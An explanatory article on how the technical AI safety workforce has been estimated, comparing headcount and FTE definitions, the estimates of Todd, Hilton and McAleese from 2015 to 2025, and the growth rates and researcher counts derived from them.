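# Estimates of the technical AI safety workforce and of research output per researcher

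## What is being counted, and why

Technical AI safety research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. Researchers work at AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and a few government bodies, and some work alone on grants. Nobody keeps a register of them. Various people have tried to estimate their number since the mid-2010s, and their answers differ partly because the field has grown and partly because they counted different groups.

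The work ranges from the very practical to the very abstract. 80,000 Hours, in its careers guide *AI safety technical research*, calls the practical end empirical. Researchers there run experiments on existing models to find risks and ways to reduce them. Some test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, as the non-profit METR did with GPT-4. Others do interpretability, which means finding out why a model does what it does and explaining it in terms people can understand. At the theoretical end, researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet, look for properties that would make such systems safe, and try to design algorithms with those properties. Many spend much of their time proving theorems.

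Governance work has the same aim but uses other tools, such as laws, technical standards and company policies. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) classifies it as non-technical research, along with "meta-level" work such as the post itself.

Capabilities research is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful or useful. It differs from safety research in its purpose, which is hard to see from outside. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product. This overlap is unlikely to go away because, as 80,000 Hours notes, a safety method only helps in practice if the system stays useful enough to compete with less safe ones.

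Estimators also have to decide which risks count. McAleese counts only work that aims to reduce existential risk (human extinction, or a disaster of comparable permanence), so he leaves out work on self-driving car safety and algorithmic bias. But plenty of university research is relevant to existential risk without stating that aim. Counting by stated aims misses this research, while including it on the basis of relevance requires a judgement call about a large part of machine learning.

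### Headcount, full-time equivalents and growth

The units come from official statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the international standard for measuring research and development (R&D), and it contains two ways of counting people. A headcount is the number of individuals who contribute, whatever share of their time they give. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount spread over several people. For any one person:

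FTE = hours spent on research in the year ÷ hours in a full-time working year

Suppose a university group consists of a professor who gives 30% of her time to safety research, two doctoral students who give all of theirs, and a visiting engineer who works on it full time for six months. The headcount is 4, and the FTE total is 0.3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.8. By convention, nobody counts as more than 1 FTE, however long their hours, so the FTE total never exceeds the headcount.

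The OECD treats full-time equivalents (FTE) as the main figure for comparing countries and prefers them as a measure of how much work goes into research. Someone with posts at two institutions can be counted twice in a headcount, which makes it closer to a count of jobs. The OECD also advises statisticians to leave out people who spend less than a tenth of the year on research, about 20 working days, because many very small contributions can badly inflate a total.

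McAleese says his figures are in full-time equivalents (FTE), though he uses the unit a bit loosely. In his post, two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one researcher, but he also says he counts only people who work on safety full time. A professor who spends one day a week on safety would add 0.2 to the total under the first rule and nothing under the second.

An annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would turn an earlier count into a later one. If a field has N₀ researchers at the start and N₁ after t years, the rate is (N₁/N₀)^(1/t) − 1. A field that goes from 100 researchers to 144 in two years has grown by 20% a year rather than 22%, because the second year's growth starts from 120. The formula gives the same rate whether the extra 44 people are new to the field or were there all along but left out of the first count, as doctoral students might be.

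### Five borderline cases

Some of the difference between estimates comes from whether they count people near the edge of the field. The five people and three definitions below are invented examples.

The narrow definition counts people who hold a research job and work all year on technical safety with the stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The middle definition counts, in full-time equivalents (FTE), anyone whose technical research bears on that risk, whatever they call their work. The broad definition is a headcount of everyone, including support staff, whose job or fellowship during the year helps to make AI systems safe in any sense of the word.

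| Person | Narrow | Middle (FTE) | Broad (headcount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student working on robustness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability engineer at an AI company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content-safety engineer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fellow on a three-month programme | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Operations manager at a safety institute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2.25 | 5 |

A narrow count would exclude a doctoral student who studies how to keep a neural network behaving properly when its inputs differ from its training data, both because her papers never mention catastrophe and because she is not an employee. Under the OECD's rules she is a researcher, at least if she gets a salary or a grant for the work. How estimators treat people like her matters a good deal in practice, because the largest entry in McAleese's 2022 table, with 80 of his 277 technical researchers, was "Other", which covers students,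 trainees and independent researchers.

Almost everyone would count an interpretability engineer as a researcher. McAleese uses "researcher" for research engineers as well as scientists, and the OECD tells statisticians to go by what a person does rather than rely on title, degree or seniority. But the OECD's rules would classify an engineer as a technician if she mainly ran experiments under someone else's direction, so a strict count of researchers could leave out some engineers who are essential to their teams.

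The content-safety engineer builds filters that stop a chatbot from producing harassment, which is safety work in the ordinary sense but has little to do with catastrophic risk. If his employer moved him to filters that block instructions for making biological weapons, his code might hardly change. But he would then arguably belong in the middle column too, since 80,000 Hours lists research against catastrophic misuse among the approaches to technical safety.

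The number of fellows depends on when they are counted. A programme that takes 30 people for three months and runs four times a year has 30 fellows on any given day and 120 over the year, or 30 in FTE. The OECD prefers headcounts on a fixed date, which here gives 30. An estimator working from the programme's alumni list would get 120.

An operations manager does no research, but a research institute might not function without one. Official statistics count some support staff as R&D personnel but not as researchers. An accountant who works only for one research team falls into this group, under "other supporting staff", while the general accounts department of a large firm isn't counted at all. A manager who plans the scientific side of the work counts as a researcher. At a small institute, the same person may well handle both operations and scientific planning, so whether they count as a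 researcher depends on how they spend their time.

Definitions can change a total by much more than this. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimates the number of AI workers in the United States. Under CSET's previous definition, which included whole occupations, the country has nearly 28 million. The new definition includes only roles that require specialised knowledge and directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems, which reduces the total to about 519,000. Even among job postings for data scientists, only 52% met the new definition.

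Neither total is a count of capabilities researchers. The 519,000 presumably includes safety researchers who train and fine-tune models, as well as many engineers who build ordinary business software around existing models. McAleese uses a much narrower definition and would call someone a capabilities researcher only if their work advances the state of the art.

### What people use the number for

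The most common use of workforce estimates is probably to argue that the field is neglected, meaning that it has few people or resources relative to its importance. McAleese gives neglectedness as his reason for counting, writing that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. 80,000 Hours likewise cites an estimate of around 300 people in 2022 and calls the field highly neglected.

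This assumes diminishing returns. Early researchers take the most promising problems, so each doubling of the workforce is thought to produce about the same amount of progress. Progress then grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, N, and one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/N. A newcomer adds ten times as much when there are 300 researchers as when there are 3,000. If the true number is twice the estimate, a career in the field contributes half as much as the estimate suggests.

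The curve may not have this shape in a field so young. 80,000 Hours also says that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get, which suggests that a field can be badly short of people and still have little room for another junior researcher. The size of the workforce isn't enough to tell whether there is room. For someone choosing a career, the middle definition seems the most useful of the three, because it includes the people whose work could substitute for theirs, whether or not those people would call it safety.

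Funders and training programmes may care more about growth, and measuring growth depends more on counting consistently than on getting the field's boundary right. An estimator who misses the same third of the field every year will still get the growth rate right, but will overstate growth if they get better at finding people.

People also use the number of researchers to judge how productive the field is. Output per researcher is a measure of research, such as papers, divided by the number of researchers who produced it. If a field publishes 300 papers in a year, a narrow count of 150 people gives two papers each, and a broad count of 600 gives half a paper each. The count has to cover the same people who wrote the papers. If doctoral students write a third of the papers but the count leaves them out, everyone else looks 50% more productive than they are. McAleese expects the number of posts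 and papers to rise in step with the number of researchers, though he adds that more posts need not mean faster progress. People also disagree about whether output per researcher is a fair standard for a small field.

### Why there is no official statistic

Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, publishes counts of R&D personnel in both full-time equivalents (FTE) and headcount. It breaks these down by sector, field of research, industry and region, among others, but lists no breakdown for AI safety. A safety researcher at a university is presumably counted with the computer scientists, and one at a company with everyone else doing R&D in that industry.

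Occupational codes don't help either, because the United States has no code for AI work as a whole, let alone for AI safety. CSET wrote in April 2026 that official labour statistics "do not neatly capture AI work", and that occupational categories lag behind the technology and put very different jobs under one label. Counts based on these categories can therefore include people who don't build AI systems and miss people who build them under another job title.

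The remaining source is the employers themselves. Some countries legally require firms to answer official R&D surveys, but companies are free to ignore a private estimator's questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies nine questions about their safety practices, frameworks and teams for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that only five of nine companies completed the survey for the institute's 2026 report, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson relied on what she called "a rough estimate" when she wrote about safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026).

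Published estimates of the technical AI safety workforce run from a few dozen people around 2015 to about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025. Broader definitions give several times more.

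## Individual guesses and database estimates, 2015 to 2025

Before 2022, most quoted figures for the field's size were guesses by people working in or close to it. These guesses had some basis, because there were so few safety groups that one well-connected person could know most of them.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a typical guess on Twitter in 2022 while arguing against the idea that AI safety already had enough people. He estimated there were about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 researchers in total, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* lists Todd's figures along with most of the other estimates from this period.

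Growth from 30 to 100 in five years is about 27% a year. But both numbers are very round. If the true numbers were 40 and 80, the field grew by 15% a year, and if they were 20 and 150, it grew by 50%. Todd's figures are decent evidence that the field was tiny and growing, but only weak evidence of how fast it grew.

Two other early figures are second-hand and harder to check. One participant recalled that at most 30 people worked on AI safety in 2015. A 2018 count on the online forum LessWrong came to 37 safety-focused researchers plus those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese puts MIRI at 10 researchers in 2022. If it had about as many in 2018, the 2018 total would be a little under 50.

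For 2021, McAleese lists the State of AI Report, an annual slide deck by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. McAleese also lists a Vox article, two forum posts from 2022, and a figure for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many safety researchers.

| Year | Figure | Source | Definition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | A participant | People working on AI safety | Memory, second-hand |
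| 2017 | About 30 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Personal knowledge, stated in 2022 |
| 2018 | 37, plus MIRI | LessWrong count | Safety-focused researchers | Forum count, second-hand |
| 2020 | About 50 | Vox | Full-time technical researchers | Press article |
| 2021 | Fewer than 50 | State of AI Report | Full-time safety researchers at major AI labs | Authors' estimate |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | State of AI Report | Alignment researchers at seven leading organisations | Authors' estimate |
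| 2021 | 450 | Effective altruism figure | "Highly engaged" members working on AI safety | Share of about 2,000 members |
| 2022 | About 100 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Ten groups of about ten |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | Effective Altruism Forum post | Full-time technical researchers | Author's estimate |
| 2022 | About 150 | LessWrong post | Full-time technical researchers | Author's estimate |

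The estimate of 450 is much higher than any other from before 2022. It probably includes people in governance, community building and other non-research work, whereas most other rows count only researchers. But it leaves out safety workers who weren't effective altruists, so it isn't an upper limit.

### Copied figures

The 2022 rows seem to agree fairly well, but they may not be independent. At least one person who repeated the range of 100 to 200 that year had no good reference for it and defended it as compatible with the 2021 State of AI slide.

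That slide gave a figure of fewer than 100 researchers at seven leading AI organisations, which left out independent researchers and smaller groups. McAleese's list cites "this presentation", probably the same slide deck, for an estimate that fewer than 100 people worked full time on technical alignment in 2021, and doesn't mention the seven organisations. If it is the same deck, the list applied an upper limit for seven organisations to the whole field worldwide, where the total could have been 100 or more.

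The next edition's figure, by contrast, seems too high. The State of AI Report's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimates that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, compared with under 100 the year before. But McAleese's table for 2022 has only 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and about 300 worldwide. The report may have used a much looser definition of a safety researcher, or applied a worldwide estimate to the labs. Either way, the jump from 100 to 300 is poor evidence of growth.

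In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that "a recent post" had estimated 300 full-time technical researchers, and that this sounded plausible to him if one counted generously. His agreement is some evidence for the number because he knew the field, but he had already seen the number when he judged it, so his 300 is not an independent estimate.

### AI Watch and the 80,000 Hours estimates

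80,000 Hours tried to base its 2022 estimate of about 300 people on data from AI Watch, a website that lists people and organisations in the AI safety community. The estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, and about two thirds of those people did technical research.

Issa Rice started building AI Watch in October 2017, and a few helpers contributed data. He describes a listing as "mostly a sociological indication" that a position or organisation belongs to the community and claims to work on safety, and it implies no judgement about whether the work helps. Rice says that he found people to add by an informal process, and that those still missing are mostly individual researchers because the site covers the main organisations.

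One reader who looked through the database while 80,000 Hours was still using the figure of 300 couldn't find the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture, Apart Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI or several well-known researchers. The database can also overcount by listing someone twice or keeping people who have left. Rice's project is still active. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch* (2017), a catalogue entry for the site's code, shows an update in January 2026 and 138 open issues.

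Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours raised the estimate from 300 to 400 in December 2022. He explained the new figure the following month in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton 2023). It is in FTEs, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of the total is technical research. He attributes the increase to a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers, so the two figures do not show that the workforce grew by a third between 2022 and 2023.

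Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. He left out people still training for such work, engineers whose AI systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose, and people whose research on other AI risks could indirectly reduce existential risk.

Hilton then made three estimates. For the first, he went through the organisations in AI Watch and judged how many staff at each worked directly on existential risk. For the second, he adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science, and added a share for academics in other subjects. For the third, he adapted McAleese's 2022 table, with minor changes to how it classified organisations.

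| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

To combine them, Hilton took a geometric mean, which for three numbers means multiplying them and taking the cube root:

Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

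Governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

These add up to 419 people, 74% of them technical, which matches the published figures of about 400 people and three quarters technical. An ordinary average would give about 458. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high estimate, which makes sense if estimators tend to be wrong by a factor, such as half or double, rather than by a fixed number of people.

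The three estimates differ most on technical research, where the estimate based on Leech is almost three times the one based on AI Watch. Much of the gap probably comes from academics, because Leech's method adds a share for them and a database of the safety community would mostly miss them.

For the combined interval, Hilton assumed that each estimate followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The resulting upper limit of 1,000 is well below the Leech method's upper limit of 1,848 for technical research alone. Averaging estimates reduces uncertainty when their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. But the same person adapted all three estimates using the same rules about who counts, and many of the same organisations must appear in each. If those rules are wrong, all three estimates will be off in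 the same direction, so the real range of uncertainty may well be wider than 200 to 1,000.

80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 people work in "complementary" roles, which roughly means support staff. Hilton derived this from AI Watch too, by calculating the ratio of researchers to staff at organisations with enough data and applying it to the whole field. The mean was 770, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. That interval ranges from almost no support staff to nearly six for every person doing direct work, so the 800 is close to useless as a measurement. Adding it to the 400 people in direct work would triple the estimated size of the field.

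Hilton acknowledged that his estimates were rough. He spent about two days on the new one, compared with three or four hours on the earlier estimate of 300. He didn't think more time would help much, since the data would still be bad and he would still have to make judgement calls. He also said the field looks highly neglected whether it has 300 or 400 people. That seems precise enough for a careers adviser who wants to know whether the field is very small, but less so for someone who wants to estimate a growth rate or the number of papers per researcher.

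### "A few thousand" people

80,000 Hours has replaced the article that contained these estimates, according to Qureshi (2025), *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. The new profile is *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Fenwick and Qureshi first published in July 2025.

The new profile cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of about 300 people in 2022 and a 2025 estimate of 1,100, which it says might be an undercount. The 1,100 comes from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) and includes both technical and non-technical work. But 80,000 Hours had already replaced the 300 with 400 before the end of 2022. Growth to 1,100 over three years is 54% a year from 300 and 40% a year from 400, so using the older estimate makes the field appear to have grown faster than the better estimate would.

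80,000 Hours then gives its own view that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks. This is a much wider group than Hilton counted. It includes people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, the main group 80,000 Hours thinks the 1,100 misses, and people who work on risks other than AI systems seeking power for themselves. A companion article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, describes the few thousand as focusing on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with people at almost all mental work). The challenges it lists include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and war between great powers.

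The few thousand could therefore include a biosecurity specialist who works on AI-designed pathogens but has never done technical safety research. Neither article includes a calculation or the share of the total that is technical, so "a few thousand" can't be converted into a number of technical researchers.

Todd now also puts the number in the thousands. When a newsletter reader asked how many people work on the different AI risks, he said he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend). He based this on knowing the organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, but had not published them.

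This is a big increase from 100 researchers in 2022. At the 27% growth rate implied by his earlier figures, 100 people would become only about 260 in four years. Growth may have sped up, but Todd is probably also counting a wider group than the ten dedicated safety groups he had in mind in 2022. Neither figure has a list of names or organisations behind it, so the two effects can't be separated.

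The reader who asked the question remembered 80,000 Hours using a figure of 200 in about 2021. That might be an older estimate, or it might be the two thirds of the 300 who did technical work.

Someone like Todd can be very accurate about the organisations he knows and still be far off for the whole field, since he has little reason to have heard of a relevant research group at a university with no ties to the safety community. The early definitions made this problem easy to overlook. A comment under the 2022 profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* suggests that people working on existential safety are probably just a subset of effective altruists. If that was true in 2022, a well-connected effective altruist could have known of nearly everyone who counted. The assumption becomes less accurate as more people enter the field by other routes.

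### Who works directly on superintelligence

The dispute in 2026 was about a much narrower group. In *PSA*, a LessWrong post of 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett claimed that almost nobody works on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent AI systems share human values or follow human instructions. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community does this.

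Their list of people who do was short. It consisted of the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing a theoretical research programme of Paul Christiano's, and probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before, along with scattered people at universities or working independently. They classed most of the community as doing indirect work, such as capability testing, risk assessment, policy, and "control", which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it had bad aims. They gave no headcount.

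The two authors later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. They also added parts of Google DeepMind to the list and said they weren't very confident about where to draw the line. Neither works on alignment, and they didn't claim that the rest of the field was making a mistake.

A reply under *PSA* estimated that "probably a few hundred" people were doing direct alignment work. The commenter included interpretability, research on supervising AI systems at tasks people find hard to check, and research on how training generalises to new situations. If McAleese's 2025 figure of about 600 technical FTEs is roughly right, that would be around half of the technical field.

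Whether the estimate is almost nobody or a few hundred depends mostly on whether methods that work on current models will carry over to far more capable ones. The commenter who said a few hundred expects many of them to, and thinks it reasonable to align slightly superhuman systems first and improve the methods along the way. Another commenter gave the opposing argument, that success on current models may be weak evidence about superintelligence, and that researchers who want results now will drift towards techniques that only work because the models are still weak. On that view, a few hundred people are doing useful work, but not the work Nguyen and Barnett were asking about.

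Even the narrow definition is ambiguous. One commenter asked whether it meant techniques that would work at any level of capability, or only techniques good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. Aligning only those first systems might be much easier, and more existing research would count towards it. The inclusion of Google DeepMind's work on debate also drew an objection. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. This won't work at every level of capability, so a strict version of the first definition would exclude it and shorten the list further.

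A narrow group like this can shrink while the field as a whole grows. For example, a hypothetical field could grow from 100 researchers to 600 while the number working on theory meant to hold at any level of capability falls from 40 to 30, because ten theorists move to experiments on current models and nobody replaces them. The replies suggest that something similar may have happened. One commenter described theoretical alignment as being in a slump, because it's hard to see how it fits with today's language models. The commenter who counted a few hundred agreed that investment in incremental improvements had been much greater than in methods that scale indefinitely. Neither gave figures for two different years, so the number of theorists may also have grown, but more slowly than the rest of the field.

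## Counts built from lists of organisations

Someone making an organisational count lists every safety organisation they can find, estimates how many researchers each one has, and adds up the results. Stephen McAleese has published two such counts, in 2022 and 2025. Their main advantage over a well-connected person's guess is that readers can check individual entries, and many did, including some who worked at the listed organisations.

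### The 2022 count

For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese used four kinds of source, ranked here from most to least reliable in his view: a web page listing all of an organisation's researchers, information from someone who worked there, author counts, and LinkedIn's staff estimates. For the author counts, he scraped posts from the Alignment Forum (a site for technical safety research) and DeepMind's safety publications, sorted OpenAI's publications by hand, and counted the distinct authors. Such counts can be too high, because a co-author may spend little time on safety, or too low, because a full-time researcher may publish nothing that year.

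Each row has a point estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence grade. Anthropic's row, for example, has an estimate of 15 researchers, bounds of 5 and 40, and a grade of low confidence. The technical rows add up to 277 researchers and the non-technical rows to 86, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. Fewer than a third of the 277 researchers are in rows that he graded "high", and most of those rows are for small organisations.

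He gave a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total. These are the sums of all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. He labels the bounds for each row a 95% confidence interval, but the sums only make a 95% interval for the total if every row is wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors were independent, the usual approximation would be to add the squares of the distances from the point estimates and take the square root:

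Distance below 277: √(65² + 20² + 15² + …) ≈ 74

Distance above 277: √(70² + 25² + 40² + …) ≈ 97

That gives a range of about 203 to 374. The errors are only partly independent, as with Hilton's combined estimate, so the right range is probably between the two.

The biggest source of uncertainty is the "Other" row, estimated at 80 people with bounds of 15 and 150. McAleese originally used the number of Alignment Forum authors to count people outside the listed organisations. A commenter objected that this counted many people twice, since four or five of eight leading authors that year already worked at an organisation in the table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and kept only those who didn't work at a listed organisation, which left about 80. This fixed the double counting, but a forum post is weak evidence that someone works on safety full time,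 which was his condition for counting them.

Commenters also got McAleese to lower his figures for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, from 30 to 25, and for MIRI from 15 to 10. They disagreed more about non-technical staff. One commenter thought the non-technical total should be about 55 instead of 93, because several of the research centres had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese deleted two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and lowered his figures for others, but he also added new rows, which left the total at 86. Todd, who had estimated 100 technical researchers that same year, replied that he had made the estimate off the top of his head. He had since raised it to 300, though he thought this more likely to be too high than too low.

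To estimate past growth, McAleese assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero researchers in its founding year to its 2022 size. He fitted an exponential curve to the resulting totals and got growth of about 28% a year since 2000. The number of organisations grew by about 14% a year. If the trend continued, the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers by 2028.

The data behind this curve don't quite match his main table. They use the old figures for CHAI and MIRI, include only 50 people from the Alignment Forum, and add up to 237 researchers rather than 277. The curve therefore started too low, and its prediction for 2025 was 484.

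### The 2025 count

McAleese found organisations for *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited each organisation's website himself. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data on organisations. For each one, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made "an intuitive guess". For large companies such as Google DeepMind, he used published research agendas and tried to include only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability.

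The first version of the post gave 645 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and asked whether the second row was for volunteers at its hackathons. The duplication was a mistake, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The revised post gives 629 FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, although the bottom line of his table still shows 645. The 25 FTEs at inactive organisations belonged to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University, all of which he marks as closed in 2024.

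A difference of 16 FTEs barely changes the total, but the error was large for Apart Research. With 50 FTEs, it would have tied with the UK's AI Security Institute as the largest organisation on the list.

The 2025 tables have no lower or upper bounds. If the 2025 total of 604 had the same relative uncertainty as McAleese estimated for the 2022 total, its range would be about 215 to 1,215. He may well have known the field better by 2025, but his method was no more exact, and it was probably less exact for many rows because he had more than three times as many organisations to cover.

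McAleese's non-technical total is even less precise. He gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published table has 45 rows that add up to 489. His total rose from 86 to 500 in three years, or about 80% a year, and much of that growth must come from changes in how he counted. For example, he put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that works on AI ethics and governance as well as the humanities, at 4 in 2022 and 25 in 2025. Someone who works there suggested that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to the risks from very advanced AI, which would be about 6, close to the 2022 figure. McAleese agreed that he may have overestimated in cases like this.

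He also says that a linear model fits the non-technical data and describes growth of about 30% a year. These two claims don't go together well, because linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises.

People were still using the 2025 count in July 2026, when a LessWrong post linked to it. Extrapolating one more year of growth at 21% to 30% gives a technical total of between 730 and 785 by September 2026.

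### Why 21% a year is probably too low

For 2025, McAleese reported annual growth of 24% in technical organisations and 21% in technical FTEs. The FTE figure depends on a simplification he introduced that year. He assumed every organisation had been its 2025 size since it was founded, so an organisation founded in 2015 that had 10 FTEs in 2025 is counted as having 10 in 2015 too.

This makes the early field look much too big. Five rows in the table have founding dates of 2015 or earlier:

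DeepMind 30 + MIRI 10 + Future of Humanity Institute 10 + GoodAI 5 + Roman Yampolskiy 1 = 56 FTEs

More than half of them are at DeepMind, which in this model has 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. Five more organisations, including OpenAI and CHAI, enter the model in 2016 at their full 2025 size, which nearly doubles the total in a year, to 108. McAleese's 2022 model had fewer than 50 researchers in 2016.

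Founding years also matter more in the 2025 model. In 2022, McAleese called his dates for some professors' research groups "rough guesses" and said the model was fairly robust to them. That was reasonable when the model started every group from zero. In the 2025 model, the groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger add 24 FTEs to the 2016 total based on such guesses.

When the participant who remembered at most 30 people in 2015 questioned the total for that year, McAleese agreed that it was too high and gave DeepMind as an example. The growth rate from 2015 to 2025 depends a lot on which starting point is right:

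From 56: (604/56)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 27% a year

From 30: (604/30)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 35% a year

Both growth rates are well above the published 21%, which comes from a curve fitted to the whole period from 2010 to 2025. The model has 50 FTEs as early as 2010, and high totals in the early years flatten the curve. Fitting an exponential to the yearly totals in the table does give 21%, so McAleese's arithmetic is correct and the problem is the assumed totals for the early years.

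He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started at 1 FTE and grew in a straight line. Applying this to his 2025 table gives about 25 FTEs in 2015, which fits the participant's memory well, but only 158 in 2022, when McAleese had directly counted 277.

| Year | Constant size | Straight line from 1 FTE | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 (one participant's memory) |
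| 2016 | 108 | 34 | Under 50 (2022 model) |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277 (direct count) |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

As McAleese pointed out, the straight line is inaccurate for organisations that hire quickly and then level off. The true figure for 2022 is probably somewhere in between, since some organisations reach most of their eventual size in a year or two and others take a decade.

The constant-size model also distorts recent growth. If Anthropic hired 20 more safety researchers in 2025, the model would add them to every year since 2021, and the increase from 2024 to 2025 would not change. Only a new organisation can raise the total from one year to the next. New organisations tend to be small and hard to find, so the last few years will usually look flat. One reader thought the 2025 curves were starting to level off like S-curves. McAleese answered that it was only September and the list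 was missing organisations that would start later in the year. That is true, but organisations founded in 2024 also contribute only 83 FTEs, compared with 136 for those founded in 2023, and they too have had less time to grow.

The list marks only three organisations as closed, so it probably leaves out some groups that have since disappeared. For example, Encultured AI had two researchers in the 2022 table but isn't in the 2025 table. These omissions create a bias in the other direction, making the early field look too small and growth look too fast. But so few groups existed in 2015 that this is unlikely to outweigh 30 FTEs at DeepMind.

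One commenter took the 21% as a sign that the safety field was growing more slowly than capabilities research, which he estimated was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If the safety field grew by 27% to 35%, the gap would be small or absent.

### Growth between the two counts

Without the models, the two direct counts (277 researchers in 2022 and 604 FTEs in 2025) imply growth of about 30% a year.

This growth rate is close to the 28% that McAleese estimated in 2022. His prediction of 484 for 2025 was about 20% too low, mostly because of his starting point. The same growth rate applied to the 277 in his main table would have given 581.

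However, the two lists don't cover the same organisations. Matching them row by row shows where the increase came from. The matching treats Vincent Conitzer's 2025 row as the Carnegie Mellon lab from the 2022 table.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 (active) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 organisations in both tables | 195 | 223 |
| Organisations from 2022 or earlier that the 2022 table left out | – | 143 |
| Organisations from 2023 or later that the 2022 table left out | – | 238 |
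| "Other" | 80 | – |
| Encultured AI | 2 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The organisations that appear in both tables grew by only 14% in three years, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30, accounted for nearly all of that growth. Anthropic grew from 15 to 40, but three organisations closed and several others have lower figures in 2025 than in 2022. At least one of these declines is doubtful. McAleese lowered the estimate for CHAI from 25 to 10, but a researcher there put the number of technical FTEs at about 18.

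The 238 FTEs at organisations founded in 2023 or later are good evidence that the workforce has grown. They include 50 at the AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 29 at the interpretability company Goodfire. Some of these people may have worked on safety elsewhere before, but their old employers would usually have replaced them.

The 143 FTEs are harder to interpret. They belong to 20 organisations that, by McAleese's dates, already existed when he made the first count. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety and MATS, with 20 FTEs each. If all 20 organisations had reached their present size in 2022, and the "Other" row included none of their people, the 2022 total should have been 420 and growth since then would be only 13% a year.

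However, the 2025 table has no "Other" row. It lists a couple of individual researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, but omits most independent researchers and students. If there were still 80 of them, the 2025 total would be 684 and growth from 277 would be 35% a year. There were probably more, given how much the training programmes had expanded.

These two problems partly cancel out, so 30% seems a reasonable central estimate, though the two lists are compatible with anything from the mid-teens to the mid-thirties.

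### Who the lists miss

A safety researcher at a university argued that McAleese had really estimated the number of people who work at AI safety organisations. That number leaves out people who work on safety at other organisations, including academics who work almost entirely on safety but describe their field as something else. It also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other work. The researcher expected the omissions to be the larger error.

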